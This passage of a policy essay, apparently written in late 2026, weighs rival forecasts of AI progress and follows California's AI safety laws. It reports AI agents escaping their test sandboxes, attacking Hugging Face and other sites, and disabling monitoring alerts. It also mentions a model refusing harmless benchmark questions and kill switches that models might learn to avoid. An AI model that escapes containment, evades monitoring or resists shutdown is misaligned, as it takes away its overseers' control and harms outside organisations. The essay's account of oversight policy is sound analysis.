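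Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

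They fit the product view better. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and difficult when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was good. But these are only two kinds of task, and models could catch up in judgement later. The AI Futures Project could also reply that much AI research consists of raising scores that a computer can check.

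Narayanan and Kapoor expect trained people to keep up with AI at forecasting events such as elections and at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear win for AI at either would be evidence against their view. Forecasting is the better test because the outcomes eventually become known. Tests of persuasion have had poor construct validity. In one study that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, some subjects risked nothing and others risked only a £20 bonus that would go to charity, so the study is weak evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

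### Right once and right every time

In November 2026, researchers at Google published a benchmark of 136 questions that most people find easy (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote four versions of each question, changing details such as names or the layout of the picture. They gave every version to each of 18 models six times, and used the answers to estimate how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would be right 16 times in a row, four times on each version.

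| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

Most benchmarks report only figures like those in the first column, where Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind the leader. In the second column it is 29 points behind, partly because it refused to answer a few harmless questions. The second column is a better guide for a company that wants a model to work unsupervised, because small error rates compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 97.8% of the time would complete a 20-step job without error only 64% of the time, unless it corrected its mistakes.

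But the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fails the same few questions again and again and answers the rest correctly almost every time. If it failed at random 2.2% of the time, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time, and it does much better than that. A business can find and work around consistent errors more easily than random ones. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

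Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow pointed. More thinking time did little to reduce these errors. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking time lowered its consistent score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3 points on vision questions.

The benchmark's design makes it hard to compare models with people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one leading model had answered incorrectly in mid-2026, so the failure rates are higher than in ordinary use. People answered the original version of each question once and got 91% right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked them each question 16 times, so we don't know how consistent they would be. The questions also need only one reply and no tools, whereas an agent that books a flight has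 to deal with websites that change.

The benchmark supports both groups' expectation that AI would master hard tests and still fail at simple things. Its results fit less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such failures will probably last much longer than ten years. The rate of inconsistent answers fell from 16.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 7.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out less than four months later. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the last errors are the hardest to remove. Developers of self-driving cars needed two decades of practice on real roads, because safety limited how fast they could collect experience. The benchmark can't test that argument because its errors have no consequences, but records of how often companies let agents work unsupervised could.

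### How far AI has spread

Judging by the number of users, AI appears to be spreading fast. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and people had taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

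Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the comparison between the adoption of generative AI and that of personal computers. Two years after the first popular generative AI products appeared, 40% of American adults had used the technology, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. But computers were expensive, and a person may count as an AI user after opening a free website once a week. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure hours of use. In the August 2024 study that they cite for the 40% figure, people used AI for so few working hours that the implied gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. American productivity normally grows by about 2% a year, so a gain of that size, spread over two years, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

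The evidence on jobs also shows little effect, with one possible exception. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records and reported in 2025 that chatbots had not measurably changed pay or working hours, ruling out average effects larger than about 1%. In August of that year, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs. Both findings could be true, because a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anybody. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention substantial losses among copywriters and translators.

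This evidence supports the view that AI spread slowly up to 2025. It can't show whether the more capable agents of 2026 have changed the pattern, so a government that relied on it now would be judging current AI by how older systems spread.

Inside the AI companies, adoption has been fast. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of AI agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days that would come to $600,000, more than the median pay reported for an engineer at Anthropic. Emberson estimates the growth rate given in the title of *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. This fits the agent view's claim that adoption by AI companies matters first. It doesn't show that the spending is worthwhile, since the dollar value of use also rises when researchers switch to more expensive models.

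Better statistics on how AI is spreading would be fairly cheap to collect. The US Census Bureau already asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The bureau could also ask how many hours staff use AI, whether it helps workers or replaces them, and whether a mistake could hurt anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these distinctions essential, and the answers would show a sudden change in either direction.

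### How much AI speeds up AI research

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of task: between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for customers.

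OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents, which could greatly affect the measured success rate. If agents succeed on 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and easy tasks make up a fifth of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate is 24%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate equal numbers of each, the rate rises to 45% even though the agents haven't improved. Changes in delegation could also hide real improvement, because researchers may trust better agents with harder work. Testing agents on a fixed set of tasks every few months would remove this ambiguity.

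Even if agents succeeded at every task they were given, the speed-up would depend on how much of the work they did. If agents did a share *f* of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is 1.85 times at 46%, 10 times at 90%, and 100 times at 99%. The real share is probably well below the success rate, since researchers keep many tasks for themselves. Because the tasks left to people limit the speed-up, the two sides can interpret the same figures very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last few tasks, which need experience of the world, to hold back everything else. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over those tasks too, which would remove the limit.

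METR has tried to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic directly. It spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR used an index that combines many test scores, which had been rising by about 15 points a year and rose by about 29 points a year from October 2025. METR's central estimate was that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

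Other changes, such as more computing power or more staff, could also have caused a faster pace. METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. That implies that AI alone made progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.7, times as fast. The result would be only 1.08 with the lowest factor of 1.1, and 2.5 with the highest. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further.

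This is the strongest evidence for the agent view from the four quantities, but it partly depends on the weakest one. METR's index consists mostly of tests with clear goals and answers that a computer can check. If such tests have poor construct validity, the index could rise twice as fast while the models' usefulness for research that requires a lot of judgement rose much less.

### The new forecasts

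The METR study led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The update also put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%, and it called for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

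The group's simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Its detailed model gave February 2027 after the group kept only the runs that matched a present speed-up of 1.7. That earliest date deserves the least weight. Before the METR study, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, and Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why it had been wrong. In the median run, AI also has the research judgement of an average human researcher by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the tests designed by models were useful.

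The forecasts have moved both ways. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and by November 2025 it was 2030. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising forecasts as evidence arrives is good practice, and so is publishing a scorecard, but such large swings also show how much the dates depend on a few recent measurements.

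### The joint forecasts after a year

Some of the overlap between the two groups' forecasts has gone since they wrote the joint essay.

Their forecast about benchmarks has held up well. They expected most benchmarks to saturate within a few years, and the leading ones possibly by 2027 or 2028. METR's task suite, which includes HCAST and RE-Bench, was close to saturation by March 2026. They also expected AI to still fail at simple tasks, which looks right so far, although they were thinking of errands on real websites as late as 2029.

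They also expected that in early 2029 AI would "not be able to independently discover new science". In mathematics this forecast has already failed, more than two years before that date. Kelly and colleagues mention two examples: formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations for flowing fluids, and a reported formalisation, in the proof checker Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Defenders of the forecast could reply that the AI did not work "independently", since people chose the problems and helped with some of the work.

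The failure counts against the forecast more than against the reasoning behind the product view. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof line by line. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the limits to appear where knowledge comes from experiments on people and organisations, as in drug trials or economic policy, because society won't allow such experiments to go much faster. An AI system that found a new medicine and completed its trials in half the usual total time would be much stronger evidence against their view than another theorem.

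In a forecast that has had less attention, both groups wrote that before strong AGI, partial automation would speed up AI research, "but not dramatically so", because some other step would become the bottleneck. Anthropic's safety policy separately defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In its filing for investors, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's public report that the company has already crossed it. The central estimate of the speedup is just under two and the range starts near one, so the evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it is strong enough to put the joint forecast in doubt.

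The last shared forecast was that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project's members agreed with this "only barely". Those who now see a more than 50% chance of AI surpassing top experts before 2028 can no longer agree with it. The two groups wrote their joint advice for the period before strong AGI, so one side may now think that period has only a year left.

### Evidence that both sides would accept

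At the end of the joint essay, its writers said they were working together on measures that could distinguish between their two futures in advance, which they thought would be an important contribution to research.

Both sides must accept beforehand that such a measure has construct validity, and each must say which result would surprise it. The AI Futures Project publishes probabilities, which make it fairly easy to tell what would surprise it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such probabilities, though they say they have tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. A range would be enough. For example, they could give one for how long AI research would have to run at three times its old pace, with no visible effect from outside bottlenecks, before they gave up their framework.

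Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments adopt "evidence-seeking policies", rules and spending meant to produce information about how people use AI and how it fails. They point out that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals actually use AI, because most safety studies examine what models could do. They want governments to fund research on this, support joint projects between researchers who disagree, and tell researchers which findings would affect a decision. The need for evidence can favour either open or closed models, since open-weight models let outsiders study risks, while a company that keeps its model closed can monitor how people use it.

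### Private data, disputed measures and late signals

The companies hold the most informative data. The claim that AI caused the faster progress at Anthropic depends heavily on METR's conclusion that growth in computing power could not explain it. The public version of METR's report omits the evidence for that conclusion, so sceptics can't check the most important part of the argument. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it, so full publication might not have produced agreement.

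OpenAI has again proposed that AI companies publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. The proposal is welcome, but OpenAI gave no date for its own next update. A company that publishes voluntarily can also stop when the figures become embarrassing or useful to a rival.

Nobody has agreed on what those indicators should be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides its measures into inputs (such as spending on agents), process (such as researchers' opinions) and outputs (such as experiments and lines of code). Each can rise without any real speed-up, because agents can write long programs and run pointless experiments. Anthropic's threshold uses the overall pace of progress, while the AI Futures Project asks whether a company could do without its human researchers. A company could pass one of these tests years before another. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details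 how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each human day, which doesn't mean that AI was improving more than three times as fast.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easy, but their answers are unreliable. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep their coding agents, but the choice was hypothetical. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February risk report, METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR had already found in a 2025 experiment that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster.

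Good evidence may also come too late. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting for proof the "evidence dilemma". METR dates the faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025 but didn't publish its estimate until November 2026. At 1.9 times the old pace, the company would have made about two years' worth of progress in those 13 months. Employment statistics, which people who see AI as a product prefer as evidence, are also slow and might reveal a sudden change only after many people had lost their jobs.

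A government that wanted to measure recursive self-improvement itself would have to start from nothing. If it advertised for a researcher on 4 January 2027, took 100 days to fill the post and then took 11 weeks to run the study, as METR did, it would have a first answer on about 30 June. In the AI Futures Project's simplest extrapolation, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in July or September.

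## What has followed the first disclosure laws

In September 2025, California became the first American state to pass a frontier AI safety law, partly to learn more before deciding on tougher rules. Within 15 months, its officials were proposing to shut down dangerous models and to limit how far AI companies may automate their own research. The proposals were mainly a response to an attack that the disclosure law didn't cover, so they don't clearly show that disclosure leads to stronger rules, though people who back the shared policies as a first step could cite them as evidence.

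### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophe, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Pho recounts that eight Californian members of Congress intervened against the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it in September and asked a group of experts what the state should do instead.

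The experts recommended "trust but verify" in June 2025. Their report avoided the more divisive parts of SB 1047, including the shutdown mechanism, according to Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms*. Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July he added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

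Senator Scott Wiener's July summary, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents companies would have to report. Under the final law, companies must report loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, though separate rules cover deception and catastrophe. The summary also promised protection for contractors, but the final law's special protections exclude them. Winshell reported that the bill also lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

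SB 53 then helped weaken a stronger bill in New York. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The governor insisted on aligning it with California's law, and the final version has no such ban and a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. Later laws can build on a modest one, but opponents of a stricter bill can also propose it as a milder alternative.

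### OpenAI's request and Newsom's order

OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 in August 2026, a month after disclosing its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as saying that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI stood to benefit from the change, because it had already reported the attack voluntarily and a wider duty would make its competitors report such attacks too. In June it had also asked Congress to copy the state laws and then override them, so improving SB 53 would give Congress a better model for the national law OpenAI wanted.

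Wiener responded that Newsom should have signed the original bill. He has a point about reporting. SB 1047 would have given a developer 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A company could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but the duty to report wouldn't have depended on an injury.

By September, Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes the change to growing public alarm. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked outside organisations, and an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned in protest. Several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for slower development. President Trump called such appeals a "conspiracy",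 which made federal regulation look unlikely.

Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on the feasibility and likely effect of four changes to state law:

- Large frontier developers would have independent verifiers based in their laboratories, carrying out periodic audits and evaluations.
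- Independent verifiers would check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must already produce.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and a verifier would keep testing whether it worked.
- The definition of a critical safety incident would cover a range of losses of control, including the recent ones.

The order binds state agencies, not AI companies. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) points out that the order doesn't yet require anyone to build a shutoff. The order did speed up the implementation of two bills Newsom had signed earlier that month, SB 813 on private verification bodies and AB 1405 on a register of AI auditors. The agency must publish its application rules for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish the first stage of work on the auditor rules by 1 December 2027.

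### The November recommendations

Four outside experts advised the agency, including Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and the Stanford professor Rob Reich. Governor Newsom released the 85-page report on 18 November. According to the governor, it recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI developers and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. This would change the basis of SB 53, which lets each company decide what counts as safe enough.

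Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that developers would have to show they could shut down their own models, and that state officials could order a shutdown as a last resort if a company refused to contain a dangerous one. People who see AI as a product can compare this to recalling a faulty car, while those who see it as an agent will want to know whether the switch works on a model that has learned to avoid it. Officials would need to know who depends on a model before switching it off, since a sudden shutdown could disrupt hospitals and emergency services.

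The report also recommends that the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, and that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The cap is the clearest move towards the agent view, because it would limit what a company does inside its own laboratory before anyone outside is harmed.

Several other recommendations address weaknesses in the current rules. The state would license auditors and could revoke their licences. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies, which now choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told state senators in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep on good terms with the laboratories. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help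 pay for CalCompute.

Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. Its spokesman, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had helped lead the expert group behind SB 53 before he joined the company.

### What is law and what is a proposal

On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another order so that agencies could prepare for the new rules before legislators passed them. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom would have preferred a special session of the legislature, because laws passed in one could take effect immediately. Any such session will probably depend on Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January. Becerra has promised to work for independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

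When California's new legislature met on 7 December, lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker also presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement and require independently verified monthly safety reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter.

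A cap on the share of computing power that a laboratory can use for self-improvement does not fix the amount. If the cap is 20% and the laboratory doubles its total computing power in a year, the power it can use for self-improvement doubles too, unless officials cut the cap to 10%. Officials would also have to decide which experiments count as self-improvement, since the same tools can help to build a better model or a safer one.

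| Measure | Date | Status on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: safety duties, audits and shutdown | 2024 | Vetoed |
| SB 53: publication, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Signed September 2025 | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405: rules for private verifiers and auditors | Signed September 2026 | Law, with agencies still preparing to carry it out |
| Order N-9-26 | 18 September 2026 | In force, but binding only on state agencies |
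| State safety standards, emergency shutdown and power to cap self-improvement | 18 November 2026 | Recommendations |
| Moratorium package and Keeping Human Control of AI Act | 7 December 2026 | Bills |

California has added rules for verifiers and auditors, which support disclosure, but has not limited what frontier developers may build. Newsom signed SB 53 about a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new bills are at the start of the same process.

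### The lawsuits against OpenAI

States have meanwhile tried the product view's usual remedy of holding a company responsible under laws that apply to every business. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted, or failed to discourage, suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

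On 16 November, California filed its own suit over the attack on Hugging Face. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The company says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

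Bonta treats the event as ordinary corporate carelessness, while people who see AI as an agent see it as an early loss of control. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent can pursue an aim that nobody gave it and its developer can still be at fault for failing to guard against that.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

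The suit names two legal grounds other than SB 53. One is California's unfair competition law, which covers deceptive, unfair and unlawful business practices and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under that law, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The other ground is public nuisance, which lets a state sue over a danger to the community. It can lead to large settlements, but often works too slowly to do much to control an industry that releases new models every few months. California local governments began a nuisance case over lead paint in 2000, and the manufacturers settled it for $305 million in 2019.

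### Did the lawsuits depend on disclosure?

OpenAI's voluntary publications supplied some of the evidence in the California case. Boone reports that Bonta cited an October disclosure that OpenAI's internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cited a later research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The complaint's figures for how many agents took part match those in the METR investigation.

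Bonta's office also obtained information directly from OpenAI. He began investigating after the attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). His press release gives the number as "at least 80". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. He therefore built a case without relying on mandatory public reports, though a company under investigation has more reason to resist questions than one filing a routine report.

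Published safety promises can still matter in such a case. Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it tested its models under strict control. If a company has published a detailed plan, a court can compare the plan with the company's conduct. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In principle, the state could use a breach of that rule as the "unlawful" practice in an unfair competition case.

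The suit also makes voluntary disclosure riskier. OpenAI's own reports now help the other side, so its lawyers may advise the company to publish less.

The lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on users depend even less on SB 53, whose required reports concern catastrophic risk. Lawyers need conversations, complaints and records of internal safety decisions to prove those claims. SB 53 also can't have prompted two earlier government actions on chatbots, because Newsom didn't sign it until 29 September 2025. In August, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children after Reuters published leaked guidelines for Meta's chatbots. On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions.

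### What moved California

The events of July would have happened much the same way without SB 53. Hugging Face alerted OpenAI, OpenAI told the public, and METR investigated by invitation. In his September order, Newsom cited as reasons the agents' attacks, apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and calls from within the industry for stricter rules. He didn't cite any safety plan or incident report filed under SB 53.

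The attack was therefore probably the main cause, with voluntary disclosure making it far more useful to legislators. Without OpenAI's account and METR's investigation, legislators might have known that someone had hacked Hugging Face but not that hundreds of AI agents had cooperated to do it. The RubyGems attack, which OpenAI did not disclose, had no comparable effect during the four months before outside researchers traced it.

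Politics mattered too. Lost Coast Outpost notes that people widely expect Newsom to run for president. He released the recommendations during a visit to Washington while criticising Trump for leaving AI companies to police themselves. When reporters asked whether his planned December order was meant to influence Becerra, he said he was simply doing his job. Voters' alarm and Newsom's national ambitions might have led to a similar programme even without SB 53.

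Congress heard the same news but had not passed a frontier safety law by early December. California, which already had such a law in SB 53, moved faster. This comparison doesn't show whether SB 53 was the reason, because Democrats control California's government and many leading AI companies have their headquarters there.

Illinois provides better evidence that disclosure rules can grow without a dramatic incident. OpenAI's federal blueprint of 2 June, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, treated Illinois's SB 315 as a model alongside the California and New York laws and proposed yearly independent audits. Policymakers and at least one major developer were therefore already moving from publication towards outside checks. Moves towards shutdown powers and limits on research came only after the incidents.

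### What SB 53 contributed

Two of the four changes in Newsom's order, checking companies' filings and widening the definition of an incident, directly amend the system SB 53 created. The other two, outside auditors and a kill switch, build on ideas in SB 1047, the rejected bill that SB 53 replaced.

The law's definitions also saved time, because Newsom could address his proposals to "large frontier developers" without first settling which companies he meant. The recommendation to cut the reporting deadline to 48 hours would change one number, and extending whistleblower protection to contractors would add them to the list of people covered. Legislators can see exactly what each proposal would change, though they still have to debate whether it is wise.

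The role of the Office of Emergency Services also carried over from the first disclosure laws. The office already receives incident reports, and it advised on the November recommendations. Under the Bonta and Becker bill, it would also set limits on self-improvement, which is much harder. An office that can process a report about a cyberattack may not know how much computing power a laboratory can safely use for automated research. Still, giving new powers to an existing agency is quicker than creating one.

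Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and say that it should not be the "final chapter". The most influential evidence so far has been the law's failure to cover the Hugging Face attack. After state officials said the attack fell below the threshold, it became much harder to defend the narrow definition by arguing, as someone could have before July, that anything serious enough to matter would qualify.

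### The federal path

Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A federal floor would let states add stricter rules, whereas a ceiling would override them, which lawyers call *preemption*.

OpenAI's blueprint proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the main state duties into national law, add testing by CAISI, and then preempt state laws on the same frontier safety risks. States could still legislate on matters such as child protection and electricity. A single set of rules would save companies from following many different ones, which matters most to small developers with few lawyers. But this kind of preemption would be most likely to block the proposals that matter most to California, including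 a cap on recursive self-improvement.

The order in which federal rules take effect could matter as much as their content. Khan warns that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests, measurements and auditors that the national system requires. Until then, the state duties would be gone and their replacements wouldn't work yet.

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents count. If Congress overrode the state AI laws in mid-2027 and it took just as long to define which AI incidents count, developers would have no settled national reporting duty until at least mid-2031. Until then, they couldn't be sure whether they had to report even the few incidents that SB 53 covers today.

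Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working. It could also adopt the existing state text as a temporary national rule. Khan notes that transparency is the easiest duty to transfer, because templates already exist. Definitions would still cause trouble, since courts could spend years deciding which state laws survive under a phrase like "the same frontier safety risks".

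The main bipartisan proposal in the House is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Like OpenAI's blueprint, it includes incident reporting. Khan estimates it would mean about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times the centre's current budget. More money wouldn't close the gap by itself, because an agency can receive its budget long before it has a working test.

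The White House has also tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, but the prospect of a federal lawsuit may make legislators more cautious.

### Telling the government first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said they had told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and say the weaknesses don't affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.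 The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

SB 53 has no reporting category for this discovery. It was not an incident in the ordinary sense, since nobody lost control of a model, stole its weights or suffered an injury. Publishing it immediately would have been reckless, because attackers could have used the method before anyone had replaced the affected systems. Security researchers have long handled software flaws in a similar way, by telling the maker privately and publishing after a repair. A weakness in widely used cryptography is harder to repair, since thousands of organisations may have to change their systems.

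The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. If the report is right, a private disclosure led directly to a request to limit research, without a new law, a published standard or a public hearing.

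This is encouraging in one respect for people with the agent view, because officials responded to a dangerous capability before anyone had used it to cause harm. But outsiders can't tell whether the request was justified, how the companies answered, or whether other developers are close to the same result. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same argument against nonproliferation.

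The NSA has sought voluntary restraint from cryptographers before. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended that researchers let the agency review cryptography papers before publication, though researchers could refuse. A university mathematician risked little by refusing. Anthropic and OpenAI may find it harder to refuse because they need the government's goodwill on regulation, contracts and the release of their next models.

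## What the shared policies leave undecided

OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR have published accounts of the July attack, and people who disagree about AI mostly rely on the same ones. The shared policies should provide this kind of information, so the attack gives a fair idea of what happens when everyone has it. People still disagree about what went wrong and what governments should do about it.

### Rival readings of the attack

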